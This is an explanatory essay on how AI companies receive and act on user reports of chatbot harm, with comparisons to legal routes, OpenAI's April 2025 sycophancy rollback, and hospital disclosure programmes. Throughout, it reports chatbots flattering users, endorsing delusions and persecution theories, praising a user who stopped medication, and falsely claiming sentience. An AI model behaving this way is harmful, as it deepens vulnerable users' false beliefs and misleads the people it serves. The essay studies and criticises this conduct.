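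The frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the law covers disasters such as an AI system helping to kill more than fifty people, so one user's delusion wouldn't qualify.

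Other states are also passing chatbot laws. JCOTS counted 16 passed in 2026 by the end of July, many with the same basic provisions as California's. Most rely on the state's attorney general for enforcement, and JCOTS warns that these offices are often short of money and staff.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding that they "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted by Moore and colleagues). They asked for independent audits, published timetables for dealing with such outputs, and notices to users who had received them, like those companies send customers after a data breach. Such notices would have gone further than a duty to reply, because Martin would have heard from the company without having to complain. The attorneys general gave companies until mid-January 2026 to commit to these steps, but their letter isn't a law and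 carries no penalty of its own.

But the attorneys general can sue. JCOTS lists 2026 cases by Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI and by Florida against OpenAI. Private lawsuits are the other way to force a company to respond. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide.

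The law on what chatbots say is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother's case against Character.AI go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. The agreement gave the families a resolution but left other users without a verdict to rely on.

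The table sets out the main routes.

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Penalty | Does it cover a chatbot's own output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA notice | Anyone, about illegal content | Reply "without undue delay" | Up to 6% of turnover | Unsettled for private chats |
| DSA internal complaint | Users, and people whose notice failed | At least six months to complain | Up to 6% of turnover | Only on an online platform |
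| DSA outside dispute body | The same people | Usually 90 days to decide | None for ignoring the decision | Only on an online platform |
| AI Act incident report | The company, to a regulator | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes |
| Take It Down Act | The person depicted, or their agent | 48 hours to remove | Over $50,000 per violation | Fakes on covered platforms |
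| California SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | No deadline for replying | Losses or $1,000 per violation | Yes, for companion chatbots |
| California SB 53 | Developers and the public, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation | Only in catastrophic cases |
| Attorneys general's letter | Nobody individually | January 2026 for companies to commit | None | Yes |
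| Lawsuit | Anyone with a legal claim | Often two years to sue over an injury in California | Damages | Probably, but the law is unsettled |

### Which of these would get Martin an answer?

Suppose first that Martin lives in Dublin and uses ChatGPT. He could send a DSA notice, but he would have to explain why the content was illegal, and it wasn't. He would also struggle to pick out one bad message. In the conversations Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the chatbot's messages contained markers of sycophancy.

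If OpenAI treated his message as a valid notice, it would owe him a confirmation and a decision. It would probably decide that it had found no violation, which would be correct but wouldn't answer his question. He could take the matter further only if ChatGPT counted as an online platform, which requires making content available to the public, and a private chat isn't public.

If Martin had ended up in hospital, OpenAI might have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. But someone at OpenAI would first have to read his email and recognise that it described one, and nobody would have to tell him about the report.

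European data protection law would do more for him. He could ask for his personal data, and OpenAI would normally have to respond within a month. He would get his transcripts, most of which he could already see, and perhaps a record of any safety flags on his account, which might show whether the company's software had detected what was happening. The law still wouldn't oblige anyone to explain why the chatbot had agreed with him.

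In California he would have fewer options. He wasn't suicidal, so the protocol in SB 243 wouldn't apply, and his case is much too small for SB 53. He could complain to the FTC, which doesn't reply to individual complaints. State privacy law would let him request his data, and the company would have 45 days to respond.

He could also sue. OpenAI would then have to respond formally, normally within 30 days in a California court, though the response would come from lawyers whose job is to admit as little as possible. His own lawyers could demand internal documents. But he would need to prove that the chatbot had injured him, and few lawyers would take his case, because his sister changed his mind before anything terrible happened.

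So Martin has a right to his data in either place, and to a legal response if he can afford to sue. No rule in the table clearly entitles him to have a person look at the conversations, which is what he asked for.

The law protects people much more from other users' posts and a platform's penalties than from a chatbot's ordinary conversation. The classmate can get her picture removed from a social network within two days, and a person in the EU who is banned from an online platform can usually demand reasons and a review.

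### Should companies have to reply?

A statutory duty to reply would close this gap, but lawmakers have mostly proposed other measures. JCOTS suggests requiring companies to provide a conspicuous way to report harmful interactions and to send the state a yearly report on users' complaints. Both would help regulators see patterns, but neither would require a company to reply to Martin.

The main argument for a duty to respond is that the user can't get an answer anywhere else, since only the company has the full logs. Even a refusal would let the user stop waiting and would create a dated record of what the company knew, which might matter a great deal to the next person with the same problem.

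The idea is also realistic for a large company. The biggest platforms in the EU decided more than 45 million complaints in six months. OpenAI could easily afford to have people read 10,000 detailed reports of harm a week, which would cost about $7 million a year by the earlier estimate.

Companies required to reply to complaints might just send form letters. The law can make a company reply much more easily than it can make it consider a complaint carefully, and a chatbot could write Martin a courteous, specific and empty letter in seconds. This is a serious problem for a duty only to reply, but less so for a duty to reconsider, with a named person responsible for the decision. The 39.1% reversal rate suggests that platforms often change their decisions when they have to review them, although some of those reversals might have happened without the law.

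Companies could also object that if a sympathetic letter counts as an admission, their lawyers will remove the sympathy. Lawmakers could partly address this by barring plaintiffs from using an apology as evidence of fault, while still letting them use the facts in the letter.

Deadlines can also distort priorities. If every report must get an answer within a week, reviewers might set aside urgent cases to deal with minor ones that are about to miss the deadline. The duty to answer would need to depend on severity, which could leave out cases like Martin's.

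Some people also abuse the right to complain. Under the DSA, platforms can suspend users who keep filing baseless complaints, and YouTube alone did so more than 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Perhaps nearly all of those cases involved spam. But OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, and that warning poses the same risk to distressed users as Anthropic's rule on unfounded reports.

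For a few people, a reply might be harmful. Someone who believes that an AI company is watching them could take a detailed letter about their conversations as proof. This is a good reason to train the people who write the letters, and perhaps to offer a phone call instead. Silence isn't safe either, because the same person can read a meaning into it just as easily.

The hardest choice is what to require of small companies. The DSA exempts the smallest platforms from its complaint rules, and a start-up with six employees would struggle to investigate hundreds of reports. But some of the most dependent users use small companion apps. A simpler rule could require small companies to acknowledge a report and say within a month whether they will act on it, which would take little work.

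On balance, the case for a narrow duty is fairly strong. The duty would cover reports of serious harm and require a person to read each report and say what they found and whether the company will change anything. Most of the objections are about how to write such a law, and the DSA shows that lawmakers can handle some of them. The worry that companies would send empty letters is harder to answer, and regulators would probably have to read a sample of the replies.

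## How reports reach the people who change the model, and where they get lost

Even if a law made someone read Martin's report and reply to him, the chatbot could keep telling other people that their neighbours are watching them. His report can stop that only if it reaches the people who train the model, in a form they can use.

Outsiders can see little of what happens to a user's report before it reaches the people who change the model. The fullest evidence is OpenAI's account of a bad ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, and what its employees have told journalists.

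### From complaint to fix

Someone first has to notice that Martin's report resembles others. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so one strange transcript could be a fluke, but thirty in which the chatbot agrees that someone is being watched suggest a fault.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on AI reporting, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website or another company's product, for instance) and where the person was. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Martin may not know which version he was using, though the company could look it up.

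Next, the team builds a test, usually called an *evaluation*, that checks for the fault. They might write 200 conversations in which a user grows suspicious of the people around him, run the model on each one, and score whether its replies encourage the suspicion. Without a test, they can't tell whether a fix has worked or whether a later update has undone it.

The quickest fix is to edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The company can also go back to an older model, change the product around the model (for example, by adding reminders to take a break) or retrain the model. Retraining takes longest and can have side effects. A model trained to challenge people who think someone is watching them may also challenge a woman whose ex-husband really is following her.

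### How many reports get through

Reports can drop out at every step. The table follows 10,000 harms through a company, and all of its rates are invented.

| Step | Assumed rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| A harm happens | – | 10,000 |
| Someone notices it | 50% | 5,000 |
| Someone reports it | 10% | 500 |
| A person reads the report | 50% | 250 |
| The reader classifies it correctly | 50% | 125 |
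| Someone passes it to the model team | 40% | 50 |

Only one harm in 200 reaches the people who could change the model. In most cases, the company never receives a report. It then loses 90% of the reports it does receive, over several steps whose loss rates don't look scandalous individually. Hiring more reviewers would help with only one of these steps.

For a common fault, the losses may not matter much. If one fault causes half of the 10,000 harms, the model team will still receive about 25 reports of it, enough to start work. The losses matter much more for rarer faults. Suppose a fault causes 100 of the harms, and the team investigates once it has seen three similar reports. At these rates, the chance that at least three reach the team is about 1.4%. If the company read, classified and passed on every report correctly, the chance would be about 88%, with no increase in reporting.

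The rates will also differ by type of harm. People notice a rude reply at once, but Martin noticed his delusion only because his sister talked him out of it. For delusions, the share anyone notices could be far below 50%.

The losses can also grow over time. In a hypothetical case, the same people suffer the same 10,000 harms every quarter, and the company gives a useful answer only when a report reaches the model team. Everyone who gets an answer reports again the next quarter, while half of the others stop reporting.

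| Quarter | Harms | Reports | Reports that reach the model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 275 | 28 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 151 | 15 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 83 | 8 |

By the fourth quarter, reports have fallen by 83% with no change in the product. If the company had answered everyone and only one person in ten had given up each time, it would still be getting about 365 reports. In reality, new users would keep arriving, so the fall would level off. There seem to be no figures on how many people stop reporting to AI companies after getting no reply. The nearest evidence comes from older platforms, where some of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had come to expect little from reporting.

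### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a case in which a problem took a few days to reach the people who change the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short explanation from just after OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes related to memory and fresher data.

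Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the problem worse.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions (an *A/B test*), and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines told models to avoid it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model. It later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

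OpenAI has said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. According to four employees, the version also had a commercial advantage, since users in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day.

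OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly began posting examples of ChatGPT's flattery, including one in which it said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more alarming examples, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking their medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

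By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

The public complaints came before the rollback and probably helped cause it. OpenAI says it was watching "internal signals, including user feedback" over the weekend, and it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Neither account mentions reports of harm sent through its forms or support desk. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can act fast on complaints, but it doesn't show that the company's reporting channels work.

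Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that Twitter made the pattern easy to notice. Likes and reposts pushed similar complaints to the top, and the screenshots were often funny. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. These posts led to magazine articles but not to a comparable response from OpenAI. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect this was partly because Reddit posts and news stories present one person's experience at a time, which makes it easier to see each case as an exception.

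They acknowledge a simpler reason, which is that OpenAI could fix the bad update by withdrawing it. The delusions had started before that update, so withdrawing it couldn't end them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was from late March. Altman seems to have had doubts about that version too, because he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. In May, after the rollback, Allan Brooks began the conversation that led to his delusion.

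OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let bad model behaviour block a launch even when the ratings look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

The second account is fairly good by the standards of institutional courage. OpenAI admitted a bad decision and explained how it had made it. But three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged an independent check of them. It also asked how OpenAI had told the people who received the dangerous replies. A user who had stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read a company blog post.

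### Why a rating is not a report of harm

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether someone liked a reply, but not how bad the consequences were or what the person wants done. Someone who believes a false and flattering reply also has good reason to press thumbs-up, as Martin might have done for four months.

Averaging the ratings hides rare harms even when the people harmed object. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their plans, and ten of them are becoming delusional. Of the other 990, 70% approve of a flattering reply and 60% of a frank one. Even if all ten disapproved of the flattering reply and approved of the frank one, the flattering reply would still have the higher approval rating, 69% to 60%. A company that trained on these ratings would make the model more flattering, and an A/B test based on the same ratings would confirm that users preferred it.

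A large study of Claude suggests that the ten will probably like the flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some of these users had elaborate theories of persecution, which Claude endorsed with words like "CONFIRMED".

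They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users regretted acting on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Ratings can therefore pick up harm when users recognise it, but may hide it otherwise.

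The study has some weaknesses. Users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something other than the distortion. The software made mistakes, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, but the result doesn't make the company look good.

Training on people's preferences doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Companies use these programs to score replies in training, and this one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into giving distorting replies, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how often distorting ones appeared. The preference model was safer than raw thumbs-ups would have been, but companies couldn't rely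 on it to remove the problem.

OpenAI's support desk advised Brooks to press thumbs-down on bad answers. This was a poor substitute for a report, because it would have reduced his account of a mental health crisis to a few negative votes among millions.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had reasons to worry about vulnerable users long before April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, its staff were already debating the subject in 2020, when Replika was using an OpenAI model. Distraught Replika users were writing in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. She later said that some harm to users had been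 foreseen.

Other employees thought adults should be free to use such products. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

The enthusiastic emails that reached Altman in March 2025 skipped most of the steps in the table. He asked a few senior colleagues to look into them, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails got the new behaviour "on our radar". It would have been easy to classify such messages as praise. Even if someone did see them as a warning, OpenAI didn't make a sycophancy test a launch requirement in time for the next month's update, which went out without one.

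Another warning came from OpenAI's own research. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after it had heard how badly some users were affected.

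The sceptics were right that people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more. But a company doesn't need proof of cause and effect before trying a small reminder. It could have tested one on a fraction of its users, as it does with new models. Nobody has shown that a reminder would have helped someone like Brooks, who kept going for 300 hours.

OpenAI's position, as Altman put it, is that there can be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Some mental health professionals think this understates the risk, and told reporters that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

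OpenAI has since made ChatGPT suggest breaks and begun searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped test the new model, found it better at recognising mental health problems, but said it couldn't spot harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has made "meaningful improvements" there.

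The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman later asked staff to make "better use of user signals". The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes the *Journal* as saying that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between two replies, made millions of times a day.

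Tangermann takes Altman's request to mean that OpenAI was willing to risk more sycophancy. That is possible, but "user signals" is vague. If OpenAI gave detailed complaints more weight than ratings, the same request could make ChatGPT safer.

### What outsiders can find

Users can help a company's staff spot patterns. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) describes how ordinary users detect harmful behaviour in the systems they use every day, share what they find and investigate together, often without knowing how the software works. They can find problems that formal audits miss, partly because they use a product in ways its makers didn't anticipate. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that small groups of experts still carry out most audits. The best-known examples of user audits are the ones that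 went viral, so users' failures are harder to see than their successes.

Security researchers have a more formal method called *flaw disclosure*, in which the person who finds a fault reports it privately so that the maker can fix it. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others reviewed the law and policy on flaw disclosure for AI and proposed a standard report form. Their follow-up defines a flaw broadly, as anything that lets a system break a rule about safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is an event in which harm has already happened. Martin's report describes both a flaw and an incident.

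They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases, and found five common problems:

- People struggle to find the right channel, and even experienced AI researchers often didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's.
- The systems disagree about what counts as reportable and sort flaws into incompatible categories.
- The forms range from 7 fields to 53, yet often leave out details that engineers need.
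- Recipients rarely share reports. There is little evidence that AI companies tell competitors about a flaw, even one that probably affects their models too.
- Few systems warn people that merely possessing or submitting some evidence, such as sexual images of children, may be a crime.

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting form, FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. It has six required fields, asks further questions only where relevant, and can send one report to many companies and databases at once. With it, Martin wouldn't have to guess where to write. But Longpre's team hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and the organisations that receive a report aren't obliged to read it.

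*Incident databases* make cases public. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects incidents automatically from news headlines. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that most entries are news events involving many kinds of AI systems. One entry describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition that the city had banned. These databases help show policymakers what can go wrong, but an engineer at OpenAI could learn little from them about how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations.

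Dai, Raji and colleagues want a system that collects individual reports about one product, looks for patterns over time and triggers action when it finds one. They contrast two American examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards people's complaints to their banks, which have to respond, but they know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, officials monitor the national database of vaccine side effects for any that people report unusually often. The database helped to show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly among younger men.

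Researchers can also look for patterns in what people post online. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

They also designed a method for monitoring posts as they arrive. Software sorts the posts by subject, and a statistical test raises an alert when a subject becomes clearly more common than before. The test corrects for repeated checking, since someone who checks every day will eventually see a jump by chance. When they ran the method on the old posts, it detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, five months before the emails to Altman.

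With an alert like that, OpenAI would have known where to look, but not whether anyone was being harmed. Many of the posts were positive. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The researchers designed the method after the problem had become widely known, so it is hard to know whether anyone would have acted on the alert at the time.

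Forums about harm are less useful for measuring it. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common of their 14 themes was dependency, with 176 posts, and 56 posts concerned mental health harms and harmful replies. Another 146 expressed fears about future risks, such as AI escaping human control, rather than reporting harm. A forum for people who feel addicted will contain a lot about addiction, so we can't tell from these counts how common it is among users.

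Companies can learn more from complete transcripts than from posts, even if only a few people provide them. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 harmed users and found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations, which suggests that testing only short chats would miss part of the problem. Moore and colleagues published their software for labelling messages, so a company could run it on the transcripts that people like Martin send in.

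### The case for testing and monitoring instead

A serious argument for companies putting their effort elsewhere is that reports are a poor sample of harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people who write to a company will be unusual in other ways. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who favour collecting reports, accept that some groups report more readily than others, many people won't report at all, and some will try to game the system. On other websites, crowds have organised to flood a product with bad reviews. A company that changed its model whenever complaints rose would give power to whoever could organise the most complaints.

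The response to GPT-5's launch shows that even sincere users can ask for dangerous changes. In the week after the launch, 27% of posts on the ChatGPT forum complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that at least 30% of these complaints involved emotional attachment or support, although OpenAI's figures put such uses at under 2% of messages. They take this as a sign that the emotional uses matter a lot to people, which is fair. But many of the users were asking for the return of a more sycophantic model. It would have been wrong for OpenAI to ignore their grief or to treat the number of complaints as evidence of which model was safer.

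Testing and monitoring avoid some of these problems. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and a similar one might well have stopped OpenAI's update before any user saw it. Sharma and colleagues found people whose beliefs Claude seemed to have distorted. Most of them expressed no regret, so they had no reason to complain. Companies can also use monitoring to estimate how common a harm is, because they can sample conversations at random.

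But people mostly test for problems they have already thought of. OpenAI had many tests in April 2025, and wrote afterwards that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems. Monitoring is similarly limited. For example, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud while some users were becoming delusional. Broader methods, such as grouping conversations by subject, can reveal unexpected problems, but not what happens after someone closes the app. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, whereas a report can describe what happened afterwards.

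Monitoring is better than counting reports for measuring how often a known harm occurs. Reports are more useful for finding harms that nobody is looking for, and they don't have to be representative to do that. If an engineer takes Martin's transcripts seriously, she can write a test based on them and search a sample of other conversations for the same pattern. The search would also protect the company from manipulation, because the logs would contain little evidence to support a campaign of false complaints.

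## What works better: the evidence on good responses to reports

No AI company seems to have published a trial of different ways of handling reports of harm, so nobody knows how much it would help Martin, or anyone else, to hear from the company that an engineer had used his transcripts. The best evidence comes from hospitals. According to *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020), about one in ten hospital patients suffers unintended harm during treatment, and half of these events are preventable. Hospitals therefore have a lot of experience responding to people they have harmed, and some have tracked the results.

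### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

American hospitals traditionally admitted nothing to injured patients and prepared for court, an approach known as "deny and defend". Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has instead told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. According to NEJM Clinician, an expert committee reviews every malpractice claim. The hospital admits fault and makes an offer if the committee finds an error, and otherwise fights the claim. It settles in the institution's name, which spares the individual doctor.

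*Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares Michigan's record before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

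Total liability costs fell by 59%. Lawsuits fell more steeply than claims, which makes sense if patients were getting answers and offers without having to sue.

But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years anyway. The health system was also unusual in having its own staff and insurer, so the organisation that apologised was also the one that paid. Many hospitals would have to persuade outside doctors and their insurers before doing the same. An AI company is more like the Michigan system, because it builds the product, holds the logs and would pay any settlement.

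*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that didn't, and found smaller benefits. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse. The evidence that openness saves money is therefore mixed, though there is fairly good evidence that it doesn't ruin a hospital financially.

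Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, followed 989 events in which patients came to harm. Only 5%, or about 50 events, led to a claim or lawsuit. When the hospitals paid compensation, the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* compares this with a national median of about $225,000 when patients won malpractice lawsuits. That comparison makes the hospitals' programme look better than it should, since the cases people take to court and win are probably more serious than average.

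The most useful figure for AI companies is that 91% of the events didn't qualify for compensation. In most cases, the hospitals offered an investigation and an honest account of what had happened, which is also what Martin asked for.

*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* cites a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans in which 98.8% wanted to hear about an error as soon as someone discovered it. That is easy to agree with, though, and the survey doesn't show that disclosure makes people feel better. Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, cite research suggesting that programmes like these may reduce the emotional impact on patients and regain their trust, but also evidence that the programmes don't always meet patients' needs.

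Hospitals can also miss the patients they have failed most badly. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Care forum study underscores role of open communication in patient recovery from harm events*, a doctor named Bell points out that clinicians can't see patients who stop coming because they have lost trust. AI companies have the same problem with users who cancel without saying anything.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns patient safety. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* (Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them about disclosure programmes. It found that none measured deaths, illness or other patient outcomes, and it describes the evidence as very weak. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher,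 2026), which supports disclosure programmes, lists "actually improve patient safety" among the things they still need to do.

Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) make a reasonable argument in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that safety should improve, because an investigation led by a patient safety specialist doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit and is more likely to uncover dangerous systems and badly behaved staff. Boothman helped to build Michigan's programme, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the argument applies well to chatbots, because if a company's lawyers handle Martin's report first, they may tell everyone to stop writing things down.

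Benjamin and Gallagher describe five parts of a modern programme. The hospital finds harm early, keeps talking to the patient and family, analyses what went wrong, supports everyone involved (staff included), and offers money or another remedy without waiting for a demand. Hospitals tend to adopt these parts together, so the studies can't show which matter. The analysis is probably essential, because without it the hospital would have nothing to disclose and no basis for an offer.

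An AI company could do some of this more easily than a hospital because it has a word-for-word record of the conversation, while a hospital may have only hurried notes and people's memories. But the company lacks an agreed standard of care. Michigan's committee can ask whether a competent surgeon would have made the same cut, whereas no profession has settled what a chatbot should say to a man who has spent four months coming to fear his neighbours. A company would have to write and publish its own standard, or its committee could find every reply acceptable.

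### Complaints and hospital deaths

Research on patients' complaints comes closer to measuring safety. Reader and Gillespie collected 2,017 complaints from 59 hospital organisations in the UK. Two trained coders looked for clinical problems, such as misdiagnosis or poor hygiene, and graded each from 1 to 3 for severity. Non-clinical problems, such as car parking, scored zero. Averaging these grades gave each organisation a severity score.

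They compared these scores with each hospital's death rate, adjusted for its patients' underlying risks. They also had 49,302 staff surveys and nearly 243,000 incident reports filed by staff. The severity of the complaints helped explain differences in death rates that the staff data didn't account for, which means patients had noticed something about dangerous care that wasn't in the hospitals' own records.

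The study is a snapshot, so it can't show that acting on complaints would save lives. It covered 59 of the 137 organisations that Reader and Gillespie approached, with an average of only 34 complaints each. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety. Still, other research points the same way:

- Gillespie and Reader (2022), in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, used software to find safety incidents in feedback that English patients and families had posted online. The software's results were unrelated to staff reports but were associated with death rates, and many of the incidents appeared to be unnoticed or unresolved.
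- ECRI (2017), a patient safety organisation, summarises a study of 32,125 surgical patients at seven American medical centres. Patients whose surgeons had attracted many complaints were 14% more likely to have complications, after adjustment for differences between the patients, surgeons and operations.

Many of the complaints in the surgical study were about rudeness. Nurses may hesitate to correct a surgeon who is rude to colleagues. Similarly, a complaint that a chatbot was "weird" or "clingy" could be an early sign of something worse, even if no reviewer would call it severe.

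AI companies could repeat the hospital study fairly cheaply. They could take a random sample of complaints about each version of a model, have people grade their severity without knowing the version, and compare the scores with the rate of harmful replies in randomly chosen conversations. If the scores contained information that the company's own tests had missed, that would be a good reason to read more complaints.

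Collecting complaints isn't enough. According to *Do national policies for complaint handling in English hospitals support quality improvement?*, the English health service receives over 200,000 formal complaints a year and has to investigate them. Yet public inquiries have repeatedly found hospitals that failed to respond to serious harm described in complaints. Most people who complain want to prevent the same thing from happening to someone else, and many end up dissatisfied.

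*Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes the case of Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Martha's Rule, the English reform named after her, lets families ask a different team for an urgent review while there may still be time to help. Martin's sister would have benefited from a similar way to have a second team look at his chats while he still believed what the chatbot was telling him.

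### What pilots tell NASA

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA still collects them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds.

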